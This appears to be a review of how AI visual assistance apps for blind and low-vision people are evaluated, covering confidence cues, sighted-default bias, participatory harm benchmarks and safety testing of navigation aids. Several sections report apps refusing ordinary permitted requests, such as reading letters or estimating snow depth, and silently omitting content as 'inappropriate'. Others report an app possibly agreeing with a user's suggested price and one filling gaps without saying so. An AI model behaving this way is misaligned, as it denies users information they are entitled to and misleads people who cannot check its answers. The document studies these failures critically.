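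Of Chen and colleagues' 15 participants, 14 preferred several descriptions to one, despite the extra work. Other designs may be less popular. Liu, Dua and colleagues cite an experiment in which online workers gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance on AI.

### Confidence scores

An app could also report its confidence in an answer, but Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether they wanted this. One said a figure such as 80 percent would help them decide when to ask a person to read the document instead. Another, whose app had described a cat as a rattlesnake, thought "10% rattlesnake" would have put the answer in context. A third doubted that the app could calculate a meaningful figure, since it has no original to compare its reading with. Others were too busy to care why an answer was wrong. These are opinions about a feature most apps didn't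 have, and nobody measured how it would affect users' ability to spot errors.

It is reasonable to doubt the confidence figures that AI tools give. In MacLeod and colleagues' experiment, captioning software gave 98 percent confidence to a caption describing a horse in a green field, but the picture showed an alligator on a golf course. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested uncertainty cues on the general public. Some people used highlighted words to decide what to check, while others found them distracting. Some also noticed that the stated certainty did not always match the quality of the answer.

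*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured detection and trust together. It assigned 210 people from the general public to different versions of an AI partner's messages and recorded which of the AI's moves they accepted. Four of the versions are in this table:

| AI's messages | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
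| Described | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Hedged | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Self-hedged | 60.1% | 50.2% | 9.9 points |

With generic messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedged messages more than halved acceptance of wrong moves and only slightly reduced acceptance of right ones, so people got better at telling them apart. The self-hedged version, which the paper treats as the one developers could deploy, also made people less willing to accept wrong moves, but much of that change came from a general loss of trust. If hedges on a blind user's phone worked the same way, she would reject many correct readings to catch some of the wrong ones.

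Some newer systems point to the evidence behind an answer instead. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about scientific documents and identifies the parts of the document it used. The paper notes that these references don't make an answer correct. It doesn't test whether a blind reader could practically use them to check an answer, and leaves that to future user tests.

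## What do blind participants notice that technical checks miss?

Blind users miss many false answers, but they also run into problems that an auditor looking for false statements would not flag. Suppose a woman with a nut allergy photographs a snack bar and the app describes "a granola bar in a green wrapper with a picture of oats and honey". The description is true, so it would get full marks on the scale for VisionPal's opening descriptions. But it leaves out the almond allergy warning, which she needs to decide whether to eat the bar.

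An auditor can catch that omission by listing the required facts in advance, as Garg and colleagues did for brand and variety after surveying users. A photo and its caption don't show other problems, such as answers that take too long to hear or situations where the user doesn't feel able to take out the phone.

### True answers that don't help

Object-recognition apps name the things in front of the camera. In *Exploring the Experiences of Individuals Who are Blind or Low-Vision* (India, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), seven adults in India used one for a week and sent an audio message about each attempt, with an optional screenshot. They attempted 67 tasks and judged 41 of them unsuccessful.

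| Why the task failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The app misidentified the object | 22 |
| The app gave no feedback | 10 |
| The app named nearby objects but not the one the user wanted | 7 |
| The description was vague | 2 |

An auditor who counted only false statements would flag the first 22 and pass the other 19. The apps also tended to leave out where things were in relation to each other. When a white coffee mug stood near some books on a table, the app correctly reported a "white coffee mug" and a "table" but left out the books, which someone reaching for the mug would want to know about.

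The participants knew that the app had failed but often didn't know why. Of the 33 screenshots from unsuccessful tasks, only 14 were clear and showed the whole object. In ten, the object was partly or completely out of the frame. One woman reported that all ten of her tasks had failed, and was surprised to learn that in five of them the object wasn't in the picture. The phone may have moved as she took the screenshots, so the count is approximate. For the user, these are failures that the app could have prevented by asking her to move the camera, though an auditor might discard the photos as unanswerable.

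Participants made up most of the tasks for the study, so the 61 percent failure rate doesn't describe everyday use.

### Answers that take too long to hear

In *Say It My Way*, researchers at the University of Maryland and the University of Texas at Austin studied how 11 blind people tried to control Be My AI's answers. The participants practised on five tasks in a lab, used the app for ten days in daily life, and then went through some of their conversations in an interview. They supplied 418 conversations, 363 of them from the ten days of daily use. The study is very probably the Maryland work that Mirchandani reported in October 2026, since the university, the app and the main finding all match.

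In the median diary conversation, the user entered 10 words and Be My AI replied with 160. In the lab, the medians were 20 and 242 words. At an ordinary speaking pace, 160 words take about a minute to hear, though practised screen reader users listen faster. A listener has to wait for the one useful word in a long answer, which a sighted reader could find by skimming.

Much of the excess comes from the app's design. Be My AI describes each photo before users can ask a question about it. Six of the 11 participants found this a serious limitation. One had photographed an unfamiliar room to find her keys and complained that the app "gave me a bunch of information that I did not want". Another, searching for the TV remote at home, wanted to hear only that it wasn't in the picture, so that she could quickly take the next photo. With a full description, she has to listen to the end to be sure the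 remote isn't there.

Capping the length would not solve this, because people want different amounts of detail at different times. In an unfamiliar room, participants valued detail that helped them build a mental map. When they were in a hurry at home, they wanted a few words, and one man suggested a "hurry button". Chen, Pan and Yan (2025), in *Research on the influencing mechanism of blind or visually impaired persons' evaluation*, interviewed 19 people in China and found that their needs varied in the same way. Full descriptions slowed down cooks who wanted the name and expiry date of a spice. But one man who casually photographed what was in front of him learned from the detail that there was a bench, and sat down to rest.

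### Who does the work of getting a useful answer?

The Maryland researchers taught participants several ways to steer Be My AI. Participants could rate an answer as helpful or unhelpful, ask for more or less detail, explain their goal ("I follow a low carb diet. Is this a good food for me?"), give their reasons, or describe how an object looked. The app did not carry these preferences over to later conversations, so users had to repeat them.

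Most often, people asked a question. One participant said that steering the app would not come naturally to her, because when she wants information she asks for it. Ten of the 11 participants liked the idea of describing an object's appearance so the app could find it, but such descriptions appeared in only about 7 percent of diary conversations. The researchers suggest that people often don't know what their belongings look like, and one woman could not describe her own keychain.

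Nine participants broke a task into smaller questions. A woman looking for a box of food asked which shelf it was on, counting from the top, and then how far along. Others invented their own methods. One told Be My AI that she was about to photograph her hand touching a bottle, and asked whether to move her hand left, right, up or down. Another said that she was blind and could not see what was in the frame, and then got a fuller description of the objects around the one she wanted.

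The app could give that woman the useful answer, but only after she worked out how to ask for it. An auditor who puts one well-written question to each model would record a success and miss her effort. In 24 diary conversations that took many attempts, the median was more than ten exchanges, and some still failed.

### Answers written for someone who can see

Be My AI usually described where things were in the picture, such as "top left of the image". A sighted auditor can confirm that, but a blind person holding a phone can't see where the picture's edges are. Participants wanted directions from their hand, their body or something they had already found, such as a laptop. The instruction "Press the red button" also depends on sight if all the buttons feel alike, as did the advice about glare that ChatGPT gave one of Chang and colleagues' participants. When an object was out of focus or cut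 off, Be My AI gave generic advice on taking a better photo, such as using good lighting and a steady hand.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sighted by Default*, call this pattern "sighted-default bias", meaning that a tool works as though the user can see the surroundings. They first interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people aged 20 to 54, seven of whom had used AI assistance apps. All seven complained of unreliable answers. From the interviews the researchers drew three forms of the bias:

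- Long descriptions assume that the user can pick out the relevant part at a glance. One participant called exhaustive narration useless if it did not match what he needed.
- Slow answers assume that the user can safely stop and wait. One man asked an app to tell him when it recognised a door, pointed the phone at the door for a long time, and heard nothing.
- Overconfident answers assume that the user can check them by looking. One woman said that her app filled in what it could not see clearly with material from the internet and did not tell her.

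The third form is a matter of accuracy, and an audit can catch it. The first two are not.

The researchers then had nine people find their way to a destination and pick out objects from among others. Each person used three tools: Be My AI, the live video mode of the Chinese chatbot Doubao, and VIA-Agent, an assistant the researchers had built to avoid the bias. Two coders checked the transcripts (κ = 0.82) and counted replies with visual language that did not help with the task, such as "look at", "you can see" or a reference to an object by colour alone.

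| | Be My AI | Doubao | VIA-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects identified correctly | 30.8% | 88.7% | 94.2% |
| Directions correct | 28.6% | 64.5% | 80.1% |
| Replies with sight-based language | 81.8% | 89.8% | 31.3% |
| Usability (SUS, 0 to 100) | 32.4 | 78.4 | 83.5 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.33 | 5.11 | 6.22 |

Doubao would do well in an audit of object recognition, but nine in ten of its replies contained wording meant for sighted people. If its recognition accuracy and the rate of such wording applied to the same replies, at least 78 percent would be correct and also contain such wording.

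Not all of those replies failed the user. "You can see the bottle, half a metre to your left" counts against Doubao, but a blind person could still follow it. The time people took is stronger evidence. VIA-Agent's users finished in 92 seconds on average, compared with 117 for Doubao's. On a crowded indoor route, when the researchers removed the rule that kept VIA-Agent's answers short, replies grew from about 29 words to 47 and the walk took 132 seconds instead of 96.

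These results favour a tool that its own designers tested on nine people. Be My AI's poor performance is also weak evidence of how well it does its usual work, because it relies on still photos and its terms of service warn against using it as a mobility aid. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) studied Be My AI in ordinary use, and there too users complained that it struggled to understand what they wanted and give them help they could act on.

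### What the tool leaves out

A refusal contains no false statement, so an audit that counts only errors won't count it as a problem. But it can keep a blind user from learning something a sighted person could see, as when VisionPal declined to read people's letters. In *Say It My Way*, Be My AI avoided estimating sizes and distances, even when a man asked it to guess how deep the snow was, which anyone looking at the snow could have roughly estimated. The researchers did approve of one kind of refusal, when Be My AI sent people with questions about medication to a professional.

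Omissions can be harder to notice than refusals. Be My AI once left elements out of a description because it treated them as "inappropriate". The user, a lawyer who had lost his sight later in life, wanted everything in the picture described neutrally. He began asking about images piece by piece to avoid depending on the app's filtering. Another participant photographed a large restaurant menu, and the app repeatedly skipped whole sections. She suggested that it first list the headings and then ask which one she wanted. An auditor who checked only the dishes and prices the app read out might find no mistakes.

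### Leaving the phone in a pocket

Using a camera in public can be embarrassing or risky. In a study by India and colleagues, five of the seven participants felt self-conscious about using the apps around sighted friends and family, who sometimes thought they were trying too hard to be independent. One man who had been cheated over money used an app to check his groceries and receipts, but not at a family friend's shop, because it would have felt like "breaking someone's trust".

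Strangers were a problem too. A woman at a railway station asked one participant whether he was photographing or filming her. He had used the app there before, but has since avoided using it in such places. Three of the seven participants avoided using a camera in public, and four feared that someone would steal their phone. They also had to hold the phone out in one hand and a white cane in the other, often in a crowd. Some enjoyed using the apps with blind friends, for instance to explore what was on a restaurant table.

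An audit starts with a photo, so it can't cover photos that people decided not to take, and neither can diary ratings. A more accurate app would probably not have changed the man's mind about the family friend's shop, though a faster one might have helped at the station, where people had to point the phone for several seconds or more. The seven participants were educated professionals living in cities, and the researchers caution that their experiences may not represent those of other blind people in India.

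### Do automatic scores match blind people's preferences?

The same photo may need different descriptions on different sites. For *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, researchers asked 28 blind and low-vision people about images on news, shopping, social media, job, dating and other sites, and the details they wanted varied with the site. For example, a shopper may want to know the cut of a jacket, while someone on a dating site may want to know about the man wearing it.

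Automatic scores that compare a description only with the photo can't reflect this difference. CLIPScore, for example, gives the same sentence the same score on both sites. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) asked blind and low-vision people to rate descriptions of images that appeared in articles. Participants valued descriptions that suited the article, which scores of this kind did not capture. A version of CLIPScore that took context into account matched their ratings more closely.

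Scores that compare a description with one written by a person have a different bias. Kapur and Kreiss (2024), in *Reference-Based Metrics Are Biased Against Blind and Low-Vision Users' Image Description Preferences*, found that these scores followed sighted people's ratings more closely than blind and low-vision people's. Description length was one of the factors involved. A developer who picks the model with the best score may therefore be choosing the one sighted readers prefer.

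### A preference can reward a wrong answer

Blind people's preferences are the best evidence on length, order and wording, but they are weak evidence of accuracy. In the lab part of *Say It My Way*, participants photographed a room to find the exit door and then told Be My AI whether its answer had helped. Eight of the 11 gave feedback such as "helpful" or "great", though some did not think the description was good enough. One woman called it helpful although she could not locate the door from the app's answers alone. The researchers suspect that participants wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing.

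Participants reported getting what they needed in most of the diary conversations. But a few accepted wrong answers that they could not easily check, typically about the layout of a microwave's control panel or the knobs on a washing machine. They caught errors when the answer was absurd, as when the app gave an expiry date of February 2024 for a bag of salad.

An app may also give a correct answer only because the user suggested it. Be My AI told one man that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90. He asked whether the price was actually $69.99, and the app then gave the correct price. The researchers could not tell whether it had reread the label or just agreed with him. Anyone who scored only the last reply would mark the app correct either way.

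In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, more than a third of Doubao's directions were wrong, but users gave it a usability score of 78.4, well above the average of about 68 for products in general. That score may be fair, because users still reached their destination within four minutes in 41 of 54 attempts and liked its fluid conversation, but it doesn't mean the directions were right. The three tools ranked in the same order on accuracy, usability and trust. However, VIA-Agent was also the fastest to use and had the shortest replies, so the comparison can't show how much of users' approval was due to accuracy.

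Detail can win people over too. Some of the people whom Chen, Pan and Yan interviewed found an AI tool more credible when its descriptions were more detailed. Suppose that two apps each read the same 100 labels, and that app A gives detailed answers and gets 20 labels wrong, while app B gives plain answers and gets 10 different ones wrong. Users notice half of the errors and choose the other app's answer in those cases. Otherwise they choose the detailed answer 70 percent of the time. They would then choose

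A: 5 + 0.7 × 85 = 64.5 answers

B: 10 + 0.3 × 85 = 35.5 answers

App A would win by nearly two to one despite making twice as many mistakes. Even if users noticed every error, it would still win 59 to 41, because their preference for detail would decide the comparisons on the 70 labels that both apps read correctly.

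## Who decides what counts as an error or a harm?

Before an audit starts, someone has to decide, for example, that leaving out an allergy warning is an error and that calling a cola a "soft drink" is close enough. Garg and colleagues based their rules for product captions on a survey of blind and low-vision people, but the researchers made the final decisions. In participatory evaluation, blind and low-vision people make some of these decisions themselves.

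### From test user to co-author

People can join a study in several roles, and each role gives them control over different decisions.

| Role | What the person decides | What the researchers usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Test user | How to use the tool and how to rate it | What to test and what the results mean |
| Adviser | Which needs and problems to raise | Which of them to act on |
| Annotator | Whether a given answer is right, wrong or harmful | The categories, and how to settle disputes |
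| Co-designer | What the tool should do or what the test should cover | The research question and the analysis |
| Co-author | The same as a co-designer, plus a say in what the study concludes | Often the research question and the funding |

*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) ranks engagement in four levels: inform, consult, partner and empower. Most advisers are at the "consult" level, where they comment on topics that someone else has chosen.

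Test users can have different amounts of power over an evaluation. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations* (2025), 21 people with disabilities or health conditions tested image generators with prompts they wrote themselves, so they also chose what to test.

An annotator can have even more authority. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with a Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments. A designated lead first worked with members to agree on how they wanted pictures to show them, and then rated AI-generated images from one to five. The lead's ratings alone served as the correct answers. The researchers trained a model to predict them. On new images, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the lead's, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, compared with 0.17 for the best off-the-shelf measure and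 0.10 for CLIPScore. All of these are low, but the lead wasn't fully consistent either. When the lead rated images a second time, the two sets of ratings agreed at only 0.54 on a form of kappa.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 AI projects and found that all of them let stakeholders shape the interface, but only 8 let them influence the model, for example its features or decision thresholds. Only 3 involved them throughout. In a label reader, a threshold could determine how blurry a photo has to be before the app declines to answer. Blind people who can comment only on the app's menus have no say in how many wrong answers the maker will accept to avoid refusals.

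### DisaBench: a veto over the list of harms

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tests how chatbots answer questions that involve disability. The test uses only text, but its method could also suit tools that describe images.

Microsoft researchers held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people, recruited through a disability employee network. Disabled contributors and specialists in red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) also tried out models and collected bad answers. In five more working sessions, the team sorted these into twelve categories of harm. A category stayed on the list only if testers could observe it in real answers and the disabled contributors recognised it as meaningful, so the contributors could veto even a category that was easy to measure.

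The list includes harms that a search for insults would miss, such as pity, dangerous advice, and worse answers after a user mentions a disability. In one example of dangerous advice, a blind person asks how to cook an egg and the chatbot tells them to touch the hot pan to check it. The contributors could recognise and dismiss some bad answers, but others harm even a user who distrusts the model. For instance, a very long, badly organised answer can exhaust someone with a cognitive disability before they can dismiss it.

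In one study, researchers wrote 175 prompts, 81 of them ordinary questions and 94 meant to provoke a bad answer, and gave them to three models. Four annotators with lived experience of disability judged the 525 answers, two to each answer, without knowing which model wrote them. The two annotators for an answer disagreed in 143 cases, or 27 percent. Average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.31. Kappa was among the highest for physical harm but only 0.09 for pity, little better than chance.

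A fifth rater settled the disputes, ruling 57 answers harmful and 86 safe. This rater had experience in red teaming but no lived experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own disability matched the question. Disabled people shaped the list of harms, but this rater made the final decision on more than a quarter of the answers.

Kim and colleagues published the harm rate both with and without the disputed answers. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their figures:

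| How to count the 143 disputed answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 67 of 382 (17.5%) |
| Follow the fifth rater | 124 of 525 (23.6%) |
| Count them all as safe | 67 of 525 (12.8%) |
| Count them all as harmful | 210 of 525 (40.0%) |

Choosing a different rule for disputes can therefore triple the harm rate. The researchers keep the individual annotations private to protect the annotators, so outsiders can't test other rules on particular kinds of question.

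OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 1 percent of the answers that the disabled annotators had labelled harmful, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2 percent. About one in seven answers to the ordinary questions was harmful. After the fifth rater's decisions, the harm rate was 37 percent for questions about vision and 30 percent for those about hearing and speech. The annotators' own experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but the paper doesn't mention an annotator who was blind.

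Microsoft's own model, Phi-4, had the lowest harm rate of the three models, at 16 percent. The annotators did not know which model they were judging, so favouritism is unlikely to explain this result. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that working for a company that builds AI may have influenced which harms they defined.

### Judging pictures without seeing them

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked what makes an AI-generated picture of an object acceptable to the people who use the object. Ten blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom discussed pictures of guide canes and braille notetakers (electronic devices for writing and reading braille). Groups in two Indian states discussed objects from their own regions.

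The UK participants judged the pictures with help from descriptions, which the facilitator read aloud, and from a partner. A blind member of the research team wrote a template for the descriptions, so that every description of a cane gave its shape, material and colour. Participants chose their own partners, such as a sighted friend, sibling or child, because a sighted stranger may misunderstand what a blind person needs. One partner was a visually impaired friend. Each pair discussed whether the picture could be shown to the public, and why.

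This method depends on sighted people to report what is in the picture and on blind people to say whether it matters. The template also has a lot of influence over what gets discussed. If a description left out the cane's wrist strap, the strap could come up only if the partner mentioned it or the participant asked.

The researchers turned the participants' reasons into yes-or-no criteria. A cane had to be long and straight, with white sections and a tip at the bottom, and it couldn't look like a wooden walking stick or a candy cane. A picture passed only if it met every criterion. Of 50 AI-generated pictures of each object, 40 percent of the canes and 8 percent of the notetakers passed.

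For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write its own criteria. These required a notetaker to look like an electronic notebook and have a display for visual feedback, which a blind person couldn't use. The community's criteria reject devices that look like a laptop with a screen, so a screen could make the same picture pass GPT-4o's criteria and fail the community's.

Some of the participants' views reflected wishes rather than facts. For example, notetakers have either a standard or a braille keyboard, but participants preferred pictures of the braille kind, which fit their campaigns for more public spending on accessible technology. The final criteria accept pictures of either kind.

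Even good criteria were hard to apply automatically. When GPT-4o scored the notetaker pictures against the community's criteria, its verdicts matched a researcher's on 82 percent of them. Failing every picture would have matched on 92 percent, because the researcher passed only 8 percent. GPT-4o passed 20 percent. On whether the braille dots formed valid cells, it matched the researcher only 39 percent of the time.

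Participants across the three communities disagreed about a third of the workshop pictures. Johnson and colleagues left out the most disputed criteria, including whether a cane could have red reflective tape, and they acknowledge that doing so can reproduce the dominant view. In Britain, red bands on a white cane usually mean the user is deafblind, so the question matters most to deafblind people, a small group that ten participants might not represent.

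### Five co-authors and 37 tools

In the studies of chatbots and pictures, disabled people judged what a model produced. *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (Seehorn, Jammoa and colleagues, 2026) let them decide what to build. Five blind and low-vision co-designers, who also co-wrote the paper, used an app called ProgramAT. A user describes a camera tool in everyday language, a coding agent writes it, and the user tries it on a phone and asks for changes. Over two months, the co-designers made 37 tools and went through 68 rounds of revision. The researchers asked each person for at least four tools in each month-long phase and required the tools to use the camera, but the co-designers chose the tasks and decided when a tool worked well enough and when to give up on it.

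Co-designers cared about accuracy, but they also asked what else a person could use for the same task. One co-designer made a tool that read his kitchen scale and another that helped him find his Uber. He valued the car finder more because he could buy a talking scale for $20 or $30 but couldn't buy anything like the car finder. Co-designers often accepted imperfect results from a tool that had no substitute.

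Seeing AI has a light detector that uses tones, which worked for an assistive technology instructor but would be useless to someone who is deafblind. The instructor built a detector that also gave its result in words, which a braille display could show. A sighted auditor with good hearing might have approved Seeing AI's version.

Another co-designer, a software engineer, wrote her own definition of mail worth opening and built a tool to sort her mail. She tried it first on letters whose contents she knew, partly because letters contain private information and she wanted to see how the tool handled them.

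The study gives little evidence of the tools' accuracy. The researchers checked whether the code followed the co-designers' instructions, and found that its documentation did so on the first attempt for all but five tools. They did not measure how often the tools gave right answers. If the mail sorter called a hospital letter junk, its owner might throw the letter away and still consider the tool a success. Setting the criteria gave the co-designers no extra way to check whether a tool met them.

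### Is sighted ground truth neutral?

Most audits treat a sighted person's description of a photo as the correct answer. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that this favours sighted people's ideas of what matters. ("Crip" is a slur that some disabled activists have reclaimed.) Their paper is theoretical and draws on earlier studies. None of its authors identifies as blind.

The crowdworkers who write reference descriptions usually don't know why a blind person took the photo. Descriptions also depend on who writes them. A car expert and a visual designer might describe the same car very differently, and both could be right. Sometimes what sighted people consider a good answer is the opposite of what a blind person needs. For example, many navigation systems treat the widest open space as the best path, but blind people often use objects along the way as landmarks.

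Tang and colleagues cite John Lee Clark, a Deafblind activist whose best interpreter was an amateur with strong opinions. Clark could work out what was happening in a room from the interpreter's direct, biased account. He found the "accurate" image descriptions he usually encountered lifeless by comparison.

People who stutter rechecked a widely cited dataset of stuttered speech and disagreed with the labels on more than a quarter of the clips. They noticed signs, such as breathing and changes of pace, that annotators who don't stutter often missed. The choice of annotator can therefore change a large share of a dataset's labels, though this result doesn't show how much blind annotators would change the labels on photos.

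Some questions do have one right answer. Reading "100 mg" on a bottle of 200 mg tablets, or calling a red traffic light green, is wrong whoever took the photo and whatever they wanted to know. Tang and colleagues accept that a single answer may work for some tasks, such as naming a product's brand from a clear, complete photo. One of Seehorn and colleagues' co-designers wanted this kind of reliability. He preferred OKO, which reads pedestrian signals, to tools based on general language models, because he said those always gave him at least one hallucination.

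A sighted person's reading of a photo is only evidence of the right answer. If an auditor misreads a smudged label on a medicine bottle, the ground truth is wrong, and having more people interpret the same photo won't fix it. The auditor needs to check the bottle or the pharmacy's record.

Blind people should have a say in how to score wrong answers, even when there is only one right answer. A pedestrian-signal app that says "wait" when the light is green delays the user by a minute, but one that says "go" when the light is red could get them killed. Making the app more cautious reduces the dangerous error but produces more needless waits, and people may stop using an app that says "wait" too often. How many extra waits are worth one fewer false "go" is a judgement, and the people who cross with the app are the ones delayed or endangered by its mistakes.

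The dispute is easier to settle one question at a time:

| Question | Does it have one right answer? | Who should set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| What strength is printed on this bottle? | Yes | Anyone who can check the bottle itself |
| Is the signal showing "walk" now? | Yes | A record of the signal at that moment |
| Should the app guess at a half-legible label? | No | People who would rely on the guess |
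| What is in this photo? | No, many true answers | The user, according to the purpose |
| Is this picture of a cane respectful? | No | Cane users, who may disagree |

Many requests combine a question of fact with a judgment about what the user needs. A sighted auditor can check whether a snack bar carries an almond warning, but whether a description that omits the warning has failed depends on who will eat the bar. An audit can have blind and low-vision people list the facts an answer must contain, then have someone check those facts against the product.

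### What participation costs

Taking part is work, and some of it is unpleasant. Tang and colleagues note that blind people's requests to sighted volunteers became a major source of training data for AI tools, though the people who asked had little influence over what happened to the data. Johnson and colleagues warn that even brief consultation can exploit people if researchers misuse the results or don't pay properly. Kim and colleagues limited annotation sessions to 60 to 90 minutes and let annotators hand off categories that upset them.

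Methods that need many ratings favour groups with time to spare. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* asked each community's lead to rate 300 images to train a model for that community. One community didn't supply all the ratings, and the resulting model was unreliable.

A few skilled users may also end up speaking for everyone. Seehorn and colleagues' five co-designers rated their general skill with technology at six or seven out of seven. The researchers deliberately chose skilled users to see what the coding agent could do when used well, and they say that five people can't represent all blind and low-vision people. Someone who has never used a coding tool might want simpler things, or might not be able to say what went wrong. The DisaBench workshops had over 100 participants, but recruiting through an employee network probably left out most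 people without jobs.

Consultation may also change nothing. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021), which drew on interviews with researchers and practitioners in industry, the public sector and universities, found that the people who ran participatory projects largely decided how others could take part. Constraints from above determined which topics were open for discussion. Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation and caution that participants may never see better pictures as a result. They advise researchers to tell people beforehand how the results will be used and what benefit, if any, to expect.

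Georgia Tech (2026) reported in December that five blind or low-vision high school students and two teachers had helped researchers plan an AI assistant for a music-coding program. The students wanted a guide that would find problems in their code without writing the song for them. The researchers have not built it yet, so it is too early to tell who will decide what counts as an error or a harm.

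Readers can judge whether participation mattered by looking for a decision it changed. Johnson and colleagues make this fairly easy by publishing the community's criteria along with the ones GPT-4o wrote. Kim and colleagues say that disabled contributors could veto a category of harm, but they don't name any that was vetoed, so readers can't tell how often the contributors used that power.

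## How are tools tested when a mistake could injure someone?

A blind person who gets a wrong direction can walk into a glass door or fall down a flight of stairs. Such injuries are easier to recognise as harm than the effects of a vague image description. When a tool guides someone across a room, warns of a kerb or explains how to fit two parts together, researchers can also watch what the person does next and what happens as a result. But they can't let participants get hurt to find out how dangerous a tool is, and every safeguard they add makes the test less like ordinary use.

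### What researchers measure

Task success is the simplest measure. Researchers set a goal, such as touching a particular cup or reaching a lift, and calculate the share of attempts that succeed, usually within a time limit. This measure doesn't record how the person got there, so an attempt counts as a success even if they walk into two chairs on the way to the cup.

Researchers who measure completion time have to decide how to count failures. If they leave failures out, a tool that works only on easy attempts looks fast. If they count each failure as the full time allowed, the average depends on the limit they chose. A faster trip also isn't always better. Karikari, Ampong and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence innovations in low vision rehabilitation*, describe a headset that finds signs and reads them aloud. Its users took more direct routes than people without it but were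 about 129 seconds slower.

Researchers who count collisions usually need to separate contact with the cane from contact with the body, because a white cane works by touching things. A near miss is a moment when the person stops, or someone steps in, just before an accident. Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they provide more data, but the count depends on the observer, since a nervous companion will step in more often than a relaxed one.

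For tools that warn of hazards, researchers count missed warnings and false ones. An overall detection rate can hide the most dangerous misses. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 studies on navigation aids, describes a sensor belt that detected 98 percent of obstacles straight ahead but only 67 percent of drop-offs. On a walk with 50 obstacles and 6 drop-offs, a belt with those rates would miss about one obstacle and two drop-offs. Its overall detection rate would be about 95 percent, even though it missed a third of the drop-offs, which could cause a fall.

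False warnings can outnumber real ones because most of a walk is safe. Suppose a belt checks for drop-offs once a second on a 20-minute walk and gives a false warning in 2 percent of its 1,200 checks. The user would get 24 false warnings and about 4 real ones, and might start to ignore them all.

Delay matters because the user keeps moving. One system in the survey by Zandi and colleagues sent images to a remote server and received an answer after about 0.6 seconds, in which time a person walks about half a metre. UNav, a navigation system that Karikari and colleagues cover, had a delay of 3.62 seconds, or about three metres at the same pace. UNav's users still reached their destinations every time. A delay that long may be acceptable for a direction such as "turn left at the end of the corridor", but not for a warning to stop.

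Published delay figures can also be too optimistic. Zandi and colleagues found that researchers often measured delay on desktop computers instead of phones, and sometimes didn't state whether the figure covered the whole process or only the AI model's part.

Workload, which researchers often measure with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, also affects safety. Blind pedestrians listen for traffic and for echoes from walls, and a tool that talks constantly can drown these out. Vibration can also confuse people, as it did in tests of the belt in crowded places when several of its motors vibrated at once.

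### From recorded scenes to long-term use

Tests of these tools fall into four broad stages, and a cautious developer would go through them in this order:

| Stage | What happens after a wrong answer | What the stage leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes | Nothing | Movement, and what the user would have done |
| Controlled room or course | The user may go the wrong way, but a monitor can step in | Traffic, crowds, weather and unplanned hazards |
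| Trial with a sighted companion | The companion tries to prevent harm | What the user would have done alone |
| Long-term use | The user lives with the result | An observer, so errors that nobody noticed |

Many tools never get past the first stage. Karikari and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI for people with low vision, and only four reported results from real-world conditions. Four measured outcomes that mattered directly to users, such as reaching a destination, or asked users to rate the tool. In one of these, users gave an AI system 9.4 out of 10 for assessing risks. That score shows that they liked the warnings, but it doesn't measure how many hazards the system missed.

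### Recorded scenes: Audo-Sight

*Audo-Sight* (Bradshaw, Riahi Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents smart glasses with an AI assistant meant to answer quickly when the user is in a hurry. For many urgent questions, a small local model begins the answer while a larger cloud model prepares a better one, and the system joins the two into a single reply. The first words of urgent answers arrived about 80 percent sooner than GPT-5's.

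Eight legally blind people tested the assistant, Audo-Sight, remotely. The researchers used photos taken in advance to avoid the risks of a real trip. Participants imagined ordering food in a restaurant or catching a flight, and typed questions about three photos in each situation. They did this once with Audo-Sight and once with GPT-5, without knowing which was which. Participants preferred Audo-Sight's guidance overall in 62 percent of responses and GPT-5's in 15 percent. They rated the two equally, at 4.1 out of 5, for helping them understand the surroundings.

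Hiding the names and alternating the order makes this a fair test of preference. But nobody had to find the gate, so the researchers couldn't tell whether either assistant would have guided anyone to it. The accuracy check is also limited. The researchers scored Audo-Sight's answers against GPT-5's, so if GPT-5 had misread a photo, its mistake would have counted as the right answer.

Answering quickly may also cause problems that recorded scenes can't reveal. The researchers compared the small model's answers to urgent questions with the large model's and found that the two answers contradicted each other 27 percent of the time. An AI judge gave the joined replies 68 out of 100 for how well they dealt with these contradictions, barely more than the 67 it gave for simply reading out the second answer after the first.

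Participants said a fast system that corrects itself is better than a slow one that is more accurate from the start. At a desk, a correction takes a few seconds, but on a station platform, someone who hears that the way ahead is clear may already be walking when the correction comes.

### A controlled room: Touvigation

In *Touvigation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a phone app that guides a blind person to an object and then guides their hand to it. An iPhone worn on the chest builds a three-dimensional map of the room, so it can track the object even when the camera is no longer pointing at it. The app gives directions as clock positions and distances in the user's own steps, then switches to measurements such as "two palms to the left" when the object is within reach.

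Twelve blind adults searched for a thermos cup in two unfamiliar rooms. Each made four attempts with Touvigation, four with the Doubao chatbot's phone app and four with no AI. They had four minutes per attempt, and a safety monitor watched each room.

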